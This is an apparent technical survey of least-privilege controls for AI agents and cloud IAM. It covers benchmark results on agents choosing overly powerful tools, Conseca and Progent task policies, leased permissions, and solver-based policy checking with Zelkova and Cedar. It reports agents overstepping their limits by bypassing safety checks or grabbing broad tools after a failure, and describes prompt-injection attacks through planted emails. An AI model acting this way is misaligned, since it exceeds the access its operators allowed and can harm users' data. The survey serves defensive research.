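The table gives the main score for each model. Some totals are published, and the rest are calculated from the paper's breakdown by type of risk.

| Model | Scenarios with over-privileged use |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% |
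| GPT-5.2 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% |

The two smallest models did worst, but size does not explain all of the variation in scores. All eleven models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the range of scores is more informative than any one model's score.

The type of risk also mattered. Qwen3-8B bypassed safety checks in 87% of the scenarios that offered a way to do so, but it chose a tool that affected more users or systems than necessary in only 37% of the relevant scenarios. Most other models showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer tools that remove obstacles, which fits the results, though they did not test it.

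Tool failures caused much of the over-privileged use. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. More than 90% of its over-privileged choices therefore followed an error that a retry would have fixed.

### Safety training, prompting and targeted training

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged use. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety method, AgentAlign, to two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, over-privileged use fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. The tasks in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so a model trained to recognise harmful requests has no reason to refuse them.

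The researchers also tried a prompt that told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure. This reduced over-privileged use, but the effect weakened as failures accumulated.

Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 examples of good choices. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt. An attempt scored 1 if the model finished with narrow tools alone, 0.3 if it tried every narrow tool without success, and −1 if it used a powerful tool too early. A small adjustment also discouraged long answers.

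After training, the rate of over-privileged use was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. Qwen3-8B's rate before training was 64.9%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. The training scenarios were new but followed the same script as the test, in which narrow tools failed once and then worked, while powerful tools worked immediately. The models may partly have learned this script, but real tools don't always follow it and sometimes fail ten times in a row.

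### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding a label such as "Privilege: write, cost 3/10" to each tool's description. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and compared the labels with Yang and colleagues' least-privilege instruction, with both together, and with neither. As a control, they tested labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time.

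A language model drafted the privilege labels without knowing which tools the benchmark classed as powerful. An independent rater agreed with 82% of the labels in a sample of 150 tools.

The first four columns of figures in the table give the benchmark's main score. The last two give the share of scenarios the agent completed without using a powerful tool. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No addition | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no addition | Completed safely, both |
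|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
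| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

The privilege labels lowered the main score on every model except Claude, whose score was already too low to show a clear change. Irrelevant labels about response time did not lower it on any model, so the information about privilege caused the drop. On DeepSeek, the response-time labels raised the score from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because the model made more tool calls.

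However, the labels alone mostly postponed the use of powerful tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one narrow tool and then used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools once and then used the same powerful one, which the main score does not count. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool and succeeded.

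For some models, the main score greatly understates how often they use powerful tools. Without the added labels or instruction, Kimi's main score was 18.0%, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. With both added, it still did so in 57.0%.

Low scores can also mislead because a model may have given up. Claude usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This was safe, but Claude completed only 19.9% of scenarios by any means. The instruction alone helped Claude most, raising safe completion to 30.0%, probably because it told the model to retry. After its first error, Llama often called tools that didn't exist, and the labels made this worse.

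Llama's results also show how much the scores depend on the setup. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% over-privileged use for Llama, compared with 12.9% here. The scores for Claude, GPT-5.2 and Kimi differed much less between the two studies.

For Qwen3-8B, the instruction alone lowered the score to 29.8%, close to the 27.0% that Yang and colleagues reached with training. Adding labels lowered it to 16.2%. The comparison is rough because the setups differ, but a company could reasonably try labels and a better prompt before paying for training.

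The labels in the main experiment perfectly separated narrow tools from powerful ones, which real labels would not do. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the label values with random numbers preserved most of the benefit. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues point out that a model may therefore also follow a wrong label, so the labels must come from a source that an attacker cannot edit. They conclude that labels can complement enforced permissions but not replace them.

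### Idle and exercised permissions

A fixed program usually doesn't use its excess permissions. If the shop's refund function can delete orders but its code never does, the permission causes no harm until an intruder exploits it or a bug triggers a deletion. Tenable found that 49% of identities with critical excess permissions were dormant.

An agent may use an excess permission without being told to, because it treats every available tool as a possible way to finish the task. This is much more likely after a narrower tool fails. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. When the narrow tools failed once, the shares rose to 70.4% and 87.7%. A company that tests its agent only when every service is working may see little of this behaviour.

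Broad permissions are harder to justify for an agent than for an engineer, even though companies have long given engineers broad roles. An engineer with administrator access will also look for a workaround when the normal tool is down, and in this respect an agent is more like an employee than a program. But a company usually knows which engineers are careful, whereas an agent's choices can change with the model, the prompt or even an irrelevant line in a tool's description. The agent may also work overnight without anyone watching.

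The difference also affects how companies can use their logs. In the cloud, an administrator can treat an unused permission as a candidate for removal and a used one as probably necessary. An agent's use of a permission is much weaker evidence of need. If the support agent wrote to the orders database every time the refund service timed out, its log would show regular use of a tool it never needed.

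## Narrowing permissions to what the work needs

Before removing a permission, an administrator has to know whether the work depends on it. The administrator can usually find this out from logs and source code for an ordinary program, but not for an agent, so researchers have begun to derive an agent's permissions from the task the user sets.

### Trimming a role from its logs

AWS logs requests to its services in CloudTrail. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that uses this log to draft narrower policies. An administrator picks a role and a period of up to 90 days, and the tool drafts a policy covering the services and actions the role used in that period. The administrator adds anything missing, fills in the specific resources, attaches the new policy and removes the old one. If the old policy stayed attached, the role would keep its broad permissions.

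The tool doesn't identify individual actions on data, such as reading a file in S3, so the administrator has to add those to the draft by hand. The draft also omits `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service, because CloudTrail does not track it. It may include an action that the role attempted but never had permission for, because the tool also reviews requests that IAM denied.

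AWS can also look for permissions to remove from an existing policy. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes an analyzer that flags any permission a role hasn't used for 90 days. Customers cannot change this period. The analyzer repeats the check every 24 hours and can write a replacement policy that keeps only the used permissions.

AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* gives an example in which a new policy replaces `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*` with the specific actions the role had used. But the new policy still applies to every resource, because the recommendations keep the resources from the old policy. The role can therefore still read every file in the account, the kind of access that made the Capital One breach so large.

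### A yearly job and a 90-day log

Suppose the shop has a maintenance role for its orders database. An administrator trims the role's permissions on October 1, when a 90-day log goes back to July 3.

| Permission | Job | Last used | Kept after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dynamodb:CreateBackup` | Nightly backup | September 30 | Yes |
| `dynamodb:DeleteBackup` | Weekly removal of old backups | September 27 | Yes |
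| `dynamodb:ExportTableToPointInTime` | Yearly export for the accountants | January 2 | No |

The export fails the following January. By then the administrator may have forgotten the change, and a developer may fix the error by granting a wildcard permission that leaves the role broader than before. If the administrator had done the same review on February 1, the log would have included the export and the role would have kept all three permissions.

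AWS warns customers about similar cases. The permissions for a month-end backup can look unused if the tracking period is 28 days, and so can those of a deployment pipeline between releases. Alibaba Cloud's *Govern permissions with Access Analyzer* also cautions that a permission nobody used during the analysis period may still be necessary. A longer log would catch the yearly export, but it would also preserve permissions that the role stopped needing months ago. And no log can show that a disaster recovery role is needed if there has never been a disaster.

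### Fitting a policy to past requests

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that narrows resources and conditions as well as actions. The new policy must allow every request in the log and nothing that the old policy blocked. It must also keep the old policy's structure so that a person can check the changes. The tool looks for the least permissive policy that meets these requirements.

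The tool assigns each logged request to the first Allow rule that matches it. Then, for each field of the rule, it finds the narrowest pattern that covers all the requests assigned to that rule. In the paper's example, teaching assistants access a course's files from 10.226.204.212, 10.226.211.100 and 10.226.104.212. These addresses share only their first 16 bits, so the tool replaces "any address" with "addresses that start with 10.226". The assistants uploaded files only to folders under `fall/grade/`, so the tool limits uploads to `fall/grade/*`.

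A policy that listed the exact logged requests would be even narrower, but it would block the next student's file. The pattern allows that file but has a smaller problem. If the instructor names the next term's folder `spring`, the policy will block every upload to it.

D'Antoni et al. tested the tool on 11 roles that colleagues at Amazon volunteered, each with three months of logs. It removed 76% of the permitted actions on average. The smallest reduction was from 7 actions to 4, and the largest was from 235 to 2.

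They also tested whether the policies were too narrow by building each one from only the first part of its log and measuring what share of the requests in the full log it allowed. With the first 5% of the log, six of the 11 policies allowed every request. One of the others allowed only 62% of requests when built from the first 10%. With the first half, all 11 allowed every request. The early failures came from roles that created resources at the start of the log and deleted or moved them later. This is good evidence that policies built from logs are not too narrow for programs with a steady routine, but a three-month log cannot show whether a policy would block a yearly job.

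The researchers also tried adding a Deny rule for actions that AWS had flagged as unused. At first the tool produced a rule that denied every action for all six roles in the test. It used a single pattern to cover names such as `lambda:DeleteFunction` and `logs:CreateGroup`, and the only pattern that covers both is `*`. Letting the rule list several names fixed this, and the roles lost 57% of their actions on average. But with a Deny rule in place, adding an Allow rule would not restore the accountants' export.

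Permissions in shared roles are harder to trim. Giving every user their own policy would solve this, but in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security*, Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022) argue that administrators could not keep such policies up to date as people change teams. They used access records from eight companies to sort users into new groups with similar needs. With 50 or fewer groups per company, they could remove all access to data stores that users had never opened.

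They then simulated an attacker taking over one to three random accounts. The regrouping reduced the number of exposed data stores by 86–88% at the largest company, but by only 8–22% at the smallest. Some accounts there had access to a great many data stores, and trimming permissions cannot protect data that an account uses.

### Why an agent's standing permissions are broad

Tools such as PrivLess can derive a fixed program's permissions from its source code because all of the program's requests originate there. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) describes a free tool that does this for ordinary applications. An agent's code, however, contains only a loop that runs whatever tool call the model writes, so it doesn't show which requests the agent will make.

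The permissions an agent needs depend on its task. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop's support agent needs `get_order` for one order. When a customer complains about a broken lamp, the agent may also need to refund that order and email that customer. A standing policy has to cover both tasks, so even while the agent is looking up a parcel, it can refund any order up to $250 and email anyone.

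If N(t) is the set of tool calls that task t needs, a standing policy must allow at least the union of these sets:

N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ)

An agent that holds the permissions for all its tasks has more than it needs during any one of them, and each new kind of task adds to the excess. The excess is small for an agent with three tools but very large for an assistant that handles someone's email, files and bank account.

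Even with better logs, trimming an agent's policy to match its history would at best leave it with the combined permissions of every task it has had so far. The policy would also permit any workarounds the agent used when a tool failed. AgentGuardian, a research system from 2026, learns rules from the sequences of tool calls an agent made in earlier tasks. Any method that learns from past behaviour needs a set of runs in which the agent behaved well, and someone has to check that it did.

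The alternative is to grant permissions for one task at a time. That removes the excess, but only if something interprets the task correctly and predicts what it will require. Even then, there may be more than one sufficient set of permissions to choose from. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, a system called MiniScope works out which of the permissions carried by access tokens include others, then calculates the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. The result therefore depends on the weight someone assigned to each permission.

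### Conseca: one policy per task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a system called Conseca for an agent that manages files and email on a Linux computer. It works as follows:

1. The user sets a task, such as "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent".
2. A language model writes a policy for that task. It sees the request, the tools' documentation and some facts that the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It does not see the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions.
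3. For each command, the policy states whether the agent may use it, with what arguments, and why. Here the agent may send email from Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and it may not delete anything.
4. Ordinary code checks each command against the policy. If it blocks one, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

An injected instruction can still mislead the agent, but it cannot change the policy. But the policy itself may contain mistakes. In the example above, the written reason is that the recipient must be on the list of known work addresses, yet the rule accepts any address that contains `@work.com`, including `eve@work.com.example.net`, which could belong to anyone.

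Tsai and Bagdasarian gave the agent 20 tasks and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, blocks all changes | 0.0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

The agent completed about two fewer tasks with Conseca, roughly the same drop as with the loose fixed policy. It completed none with the strict policy, but that result is less informative than it looks because every task involved making a change.

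To test security, the researchers planted one email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". This shows that the idea can work, but one planted email is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

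If the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the policy model cannot predict the right permissions without reading the email, and reading it would expose the model to any instructions injected into it.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses that kind of task. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

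1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted on Slack. The model proposes a wider policy that lets the agent read email and post to Slack. Because this is an expansion, it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
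4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow `send_email`, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, instead of relying on the language model to recognise when a new policy expands the agent's permissions. The solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one does not. The change counts as a narrowing only if no such call exists, so the agent's permissions cannot grow between approvals.

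Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads while doing office, banking and travel tasks.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

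On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent with automatic approval reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it.

The solver's check contributed nothing to the 1.0% and 3.9% figures, because the software approved every expansion it found. The improvement came from the policies the language model wrote, mostly from the first, which it wrote before reading anything an attacker could control. The check adds protection only if someone is willing to refuse an expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that malicious tool results may lead Progent's updates to loosen the policy.

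Human review stopped every attack in the test, but users in practice may approve prompts more readily. They would at least see few prompts from Progent, since only 6% of the updates in AgentDojo were expansions.

The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models resist more of these attacks by themselves, so Progent has fewer left to prevent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

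Progent also cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task has. If a customer invents a story about a broken lamp and the agent believes it, the task policy still allows a $200 refund.

### Outer limits

If a model writes the policy for each task, it does less harm when it misreads a task if a fixed policy limits what it can grant. For example, a shop could have a model write a policy for each customer's message, but forbid refunds above $250 in a separate policy that the model can't change. If the model allowed a refund on the wrong order, the shop would lose at most $250 on that refund.

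Progent supports such fixed rules, which it calls generic policies. It checks them first, and no task policy can override a generic rule that forbids a call. Shi and colleagues also claim that the combined policies never allow a call outside the set that the generic policy allows, but their published procedure does not guarantee this. If no generic rule matches a call, the decision passes to the task policy, which may allow it. Only the forbid rules are a hard limit, so whoever writes them has to think of everything worth forbidding. Requiring each call to pass both policies would be safer, and IAM already works this way when a company sets limits above its individual roles.

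The AgentDojo results are weak evidence about how much outer limits help, because the generic policy in that test forbade nothing. Its only effect was to allow some harmless read-only tools in every task.

An outer limit can also apply to a single task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts which permissions a task needs before any text from the code repository or tools is available. The predicted permissions become the limit for the whole task, and any helper agents get their permissions from within it. Later text cannot raise the limit, but a wrong initial prediction remains a problem.

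A permission limit that applies to every task must allow everything any of those tasks needs. It restricts the damage a bad task policy can do, but each task still needs a good policy of its own.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a scheme that does not depend on predicting a task's needs. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and asks for more as it works, up to a maximum set by its owner, called the envelope. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and every minute the agent holds it uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The agent sees the rate for each permission and can return one early to save budget.

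An overriding limit also prohibits dangerous combinations of permissions, regardless of budget. In the main example, one session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The restriction lasts for the whole session, even after the agent gives up a permission, because the agent may remember what it read.

The price per minute is:

price = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

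Each w is the power of one leased permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements of a forbidden combination and 3 when it has two.

Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the public repository adds an outside channel, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In the paper's example, the agent uses 93 units if it reads first, requests write access only once it understands the bug, and returns both permissions afterwards. It would use 240 units if it held both for 20 minutes.

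In another example, an agent receives a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling blocks it from publishing them because the session already combines untrusted input with sensitive data.

These figures come from a simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration, and nobody has tested the full scheme on real agents. The budget is the weaker of the scheme's two protections because it limits how long an agent holds a permission, and, as the researchers acknowledge, leaking data takes only seconds. The ceiling is stronger if every credential passes through the system and someone has labelled each tool correctly. But it also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

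It is also uncertain whether agents would respond sensibly to prices. In the experiment with privilege labels by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, the labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. However, the agent faced no penalty for ignoring those labels, whereas an agent that wastes its budget would lose its extra permissions.

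## Proving what a policy allows with a solver

Every method of narrowing permissions produces a new policy, and someone has to find out what that policy allows. There are too many possible requests to test each one, but an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to recognise an expansion of permissions, can reason about all of them at once. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a solver-based tool that AWS was already using on its customers' cloud policies.

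### From a policy to a formula

Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula about an unknown request, which has a principal, an action, a resource and possibly some context. The formula is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

Each rule becomes a smaller formula that is true if the request matches the rule. Here ∧ means "and":

rule = (principal matches) ∧ (action matches) ∧ (resource matches) ∧ (all conditions hold)

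If a rule lists several actions or resources, matching any one of them is enough. Zelkova then combines the rules, with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

policy = (allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …)

In words, at least one Allow rule matches and no Deny rule does.

Zelkova compares two policies, X and Y, by checking whether Y allows every request that X allows. The solver looks for a request that X allows and Y blocks, written as X ∧ ¬Y. If it proves that no such request exists, X is at most as permissive as Y. If it finds one, that request is a counterexample. Running the check in both directions shows whether X is less permissive than Y, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable, meaning that each policy allows something the other blocks.

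The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only whether a policy passed or failed, so a customer whose policy failed still had to work out why. Backes and colleagues listed showing users the counterexample as future work.

### Students, teaching assistants and an exam

The paper's main example uses files from a university course, `cs240`. Policy X has one Allow rule that lets students read `Exam.pdf` and another that lets teaching assistants read both `Exam.pdf` and `Answer.pdf`. Policy Y has one Allow rule that lets anyone read any file in the course folder and one Deny rule that stops students from reading `Answer.pdf`.

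Both policies concern only the action of reading a file, so the formulas can leave it out. With p for the principal and r for the file, they are:

X = (p = students ∧ r = Exam) ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (r = Exam ∨ r = Answer))

Y = (r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = Answer)

X is at most as permissive as Y because it allows no request that Y blocks. Every file in X is in the course folder, where Y blocks only students' requests to read the answers, and X never allows those requests.

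The reverse check fails because Y lets a teaching assistant read `Class-Roster.pdf` and X does not. Y's Allow rule also applies to anyone, which makes the whole folder public. That includes the answers, since the Deny rule covers only requests made as a student. A student could presumably read them from a personal account. Someone skimming Y might see the Deny rule and conclude that the answers are safe.

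### Properties written as policies

Zelkova has no separate language for properties. The author writes the property as a second policy, and Zelkova compares the two.

Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own private network. The property then has two Allow rules:

1. Anyone may read files if the request comes from the university's network.
2. Anyone may do anything other than read files.

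The second rule is there only to make the comparison ignore other actions. Any request that the real policy allows but this one blocks must therefore be an attempt to read a file from outside the network. Without the second rule, Zelkova would treat every permission to upload a file as a violation.

This property is an upper limit on what the policy may allow. A policy that allows nothing would pass every upper limit, so an author can also write a lower limit. Amazon GuardDuty, which looks for signs of attacks, uses Zelkova in this way to check that a new customer's policy gives GuardDuty the permissions it needs. For common properties, such as whether a storage bucket is public, AWS supplies the second policy itself.

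### Wildcards, network addresses and conditions

Most of the work in building the formula goes into matching text. The table shows how Zelkova translates some typical elements of a policy.

| In the policy | In the formula |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | The text starts with `cs2` and contains `/Exam` |
| `ab*bc` | The text starts with `ab`, ends with `bc` and is not `abc` |
| `cs???/Exam*` | The text matches a regular expression |
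| Address in `11.22.33.0/24` | The first 24 bits equal those of 11.22.33.0 |
| Source must equal `mytopic` | A source is present, and it equals `mytopic` |

The second row needs its exception because `abc` starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but the two parts share the `b`.

Simple tests like these work for patterns with up to two asterisks. They fail for `a*b*c*d`, where the `b` must come before the `c`, because the tests "contains `b`" and "contains `c`" don't check their order. For such patterns, and for any pattern with a question mark (which stands for exactly one character), Zelkova uses a regular expression, a more general notation for text patterns.

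An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, and `/24` means that only the first 24 bits matter, so the formula sets the last eight bits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.33.0. The solver can then prove that a rule for `11.22.33.0/24` is narrower than one for `11.22.0.0/16` without checking each address. Counting addresses is harder. Zelkova treats a policy as public if, among other things, it admits more than a certain number of addresses. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes how difficult it is to express that limit in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

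For a condition, the formula records separately whether the fact is present in the request and what its value is. Backes and colleagues show why with two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message on a condition about its source, and they differ by one word. The first requires the source to equal `mytopic`. The second puts `ForAllValues` in front of the same comparison, which changes the formula:

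first policy: (source is present) ∧ (source = mytopic)

second policy: (source is present) ⇒ (source = mytopic)

The arrow means "if … then". A request with no source satisfies the second formula because there is nothing to compare, so anyone can send messages to the second queue by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly reports that the first queue is closed to the world and the second is open.

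### Searching for patterns and trying requests

Some AWS customers had written their own checks, which searched the text of a policy for warning signs such as a wildcard in the principal. Such checks can fail to distinguish the two queue policies, because both have a wildcard as the principal and a condition that names the source. A check that rejects every wildcard principal rejects both policies, and a check that accepts a wildcard with a condition passes both.

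Even with a special case for `ForAllValues`, the check would need more special cases for the other operators, and it would still have to work out the combined effect of the Allow and Deny rules.

The alternative is to try requests. According to AWS, its simulator tests individual requests, whereas Zelkova covers all possible requests. The simulator is simpler for finding out why a particular request failed, but it can't establish that nobody outside the company can read a folder. A file name of just ten lower-case letters has about 141 trillion possible values, and a request for each could come from any principal at any address.

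### A hard problem with mostly fast answers

Wildcards make the solver's problem PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves every such problem quickly.

The difficulty comes from the number of combinations a solver may have to consider. If it builds a file name letter by letter to match some patterns and avoid others, then after each letter it has to track how far the name has got through every pattern. Ten patterns with 20 possible positions in each could produce 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 trillion.

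Real policies rarely come close to this. In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. Patterns that need regular expressions are rare, so most formulas contain only simple tests on text.

Zelkova also runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3 and CVC4, which are general-purpose solvers, and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that AWS built for regular expressions. Backes and colleagues counted which solver was fastest on two million checks, split evenly by result:

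| Solver | Fastest when no such request exists | Fastest when one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 965,092 | 959,543 |
| CVC4 | 34,908 | 39,932 |
| Z3Automata | 0 | 525 |

In AWS's experience, when no request satisfied the formula, the simple tests always contradicted each other. A solver can stop as soon as it finds such a contradiction and ignore the complicated patterns. When a request does satisfy the formula, the solver has to account for the whole formula, including those patterns. Z3Automata finished first in 525 of a million cases, often on problems the other two solvers would never have finished.

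The general solvers Z3 and CVC4 can fail on questions that a person can answer easily. Neither could determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can match the extra `b` and whatever the first asterisk in the first pattern matches.

The 160-millisecond figure is eight years old. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022) reports query times ranging from a couple of hundred milliseconds to tens of seconds, and notes that a tiny change in a query could make it much slower. AWS stops a solver after 30 seconds. If that happens while S3 is checking whether a bucket is public, S3 assumes the bucket is public and blocks public access. This protects the data but can lock out people who should have access.

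AWS nearly caused such lockouts when it tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. In a comparison on about 15,000 queries, cvc5 timed out on some that CVC4 could solve. Customers could have lost access to a bucket even though nobody had changed its policy. The developers of cvc5 fixed the cause, but cvc5 was still only half as fast as CVC4 on many of the easier queries, so AWS kept both. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5 is called about a billion times a day, for policy analysis and several other uses.

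The method also works outside AWS. In *CloudSec*, Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023) applied the same formula to Tapis, a platform where researchers share data and computing power. They analyzed more than 3,000 policies from one project and proved that only users with one particular role could read or write files in a protected folder. They needed both Z3 and cvc5, because each failed to find some of the proofs. Z3 hung while trying to prove that `/sys1*` is narrower than `/*`, but cvc5 proved it. On another small pair of policies, cvc5 hung and Z3 succeeded.

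### What Cedar leaves out

Zelkova's developers had to work with a policy language that millions of customers already used. Cedar's developers could choose the features of their language with analysis in mind. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe what they left out:

- **General loops.** A condition can check whether a value is in a set or a user is in a group, but it can't repeat a calculation an unlimited number of times.
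- **Stored state and outside data.** A condition sees only the request and the data that the application supplies with it, so it can't look anything up in a database.
- **Most arithmetic.** A condition can add, subtract and compare whole numbers, but in the version the paper describes it can multiply only by a fixed number.
- **Complex text patterns.** Cedar has the asterisk wildcard but no regular expressions.

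Under these limits, the shop could not write a Cedar rule that caps a refund at the unit price times the quantity, because that multiplies two unknown numbers. The shop's software would have to calculate the maximum and include it in the request.

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for a solver. It has three properties that, according to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier policy language offered together. The formulas are decidable, meaning that a method exists that always ends with a yes or a no. The translation is sound, so if the solver finds no violation, there is none. It is also complete, so every violation the solver reports could really happen.

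Groups were the main obstacle. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, so if Aaron is in the interns team and the interns team is in the staff team, Aaron is also in the staff team. Membership can't be circular. A solver without this rule might report an impossible violation in which teams A and B belong to each other.

Any one policy refers to only a limited number of users, teams and resources. The compiler lists these and rules out circular membership among them alone, which Cutler and colleagues proved is enough. Adding a statement that no team anywhere is part of itself would make the formulas undecidable, because it covers all possible teams, and the solver may then run out of time or return "unknown".

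A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve, but in tests on three example applications, translating the policies and solving the formulas took 75.1 milliseconds on average. One of those applications had only five policies, so the tests give little evidence of how long this would take for a company with thousands.

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, gives policy writers more freedom than Cedar does. They can define their own ways of combining rules and search through data. For example, a Rego policy can work out team membership by searching a graph, while Cedar has a built-in operator with one fixed meaning. Rego is based on Datalog, an older language for which no program can always determine whether two policies are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyzer for Rego would be difficult to build.

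That is a fair point about Rego as a whole, though it comes from the developers of a competing language. Many Rego policies only compare a few fields with fixed values, and a tool could translate those into formulas in much the same way. But a company would have to make its policy authors stay within that subset, whereas Cedar enforces its limits on everyone.

### What the Cedar compiler can decide

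The compiler can check whether two sets of policies allow the same requests, or whether one set allows everything the other does. AWS released the compiler as open source in 2025, along with a command-line tool. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how the tool finds a mistake in a photo-sharing application.

The original policy lets people view photos they own and any image file that isn't private. A developer splits it into three rules that are easier to read. One permits owners to view their photos, one permits everyone to view image files, and one forbids viewing private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive. The `forbid` also applies to owners, who can no longer see their own private photos. The developer can fix this by moving the privacy check into the second rule.

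The tool can also find faults in a single set of policies without being given a property to check. It reports a `permit` that can never match, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. It also reports a `permit` that has no effect because another rule already allows, or forbids, everything it covers. AgentCore runs checks of this kind when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway and, according to AWS, rejects the change if the checks find an error.

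### A $251 refund

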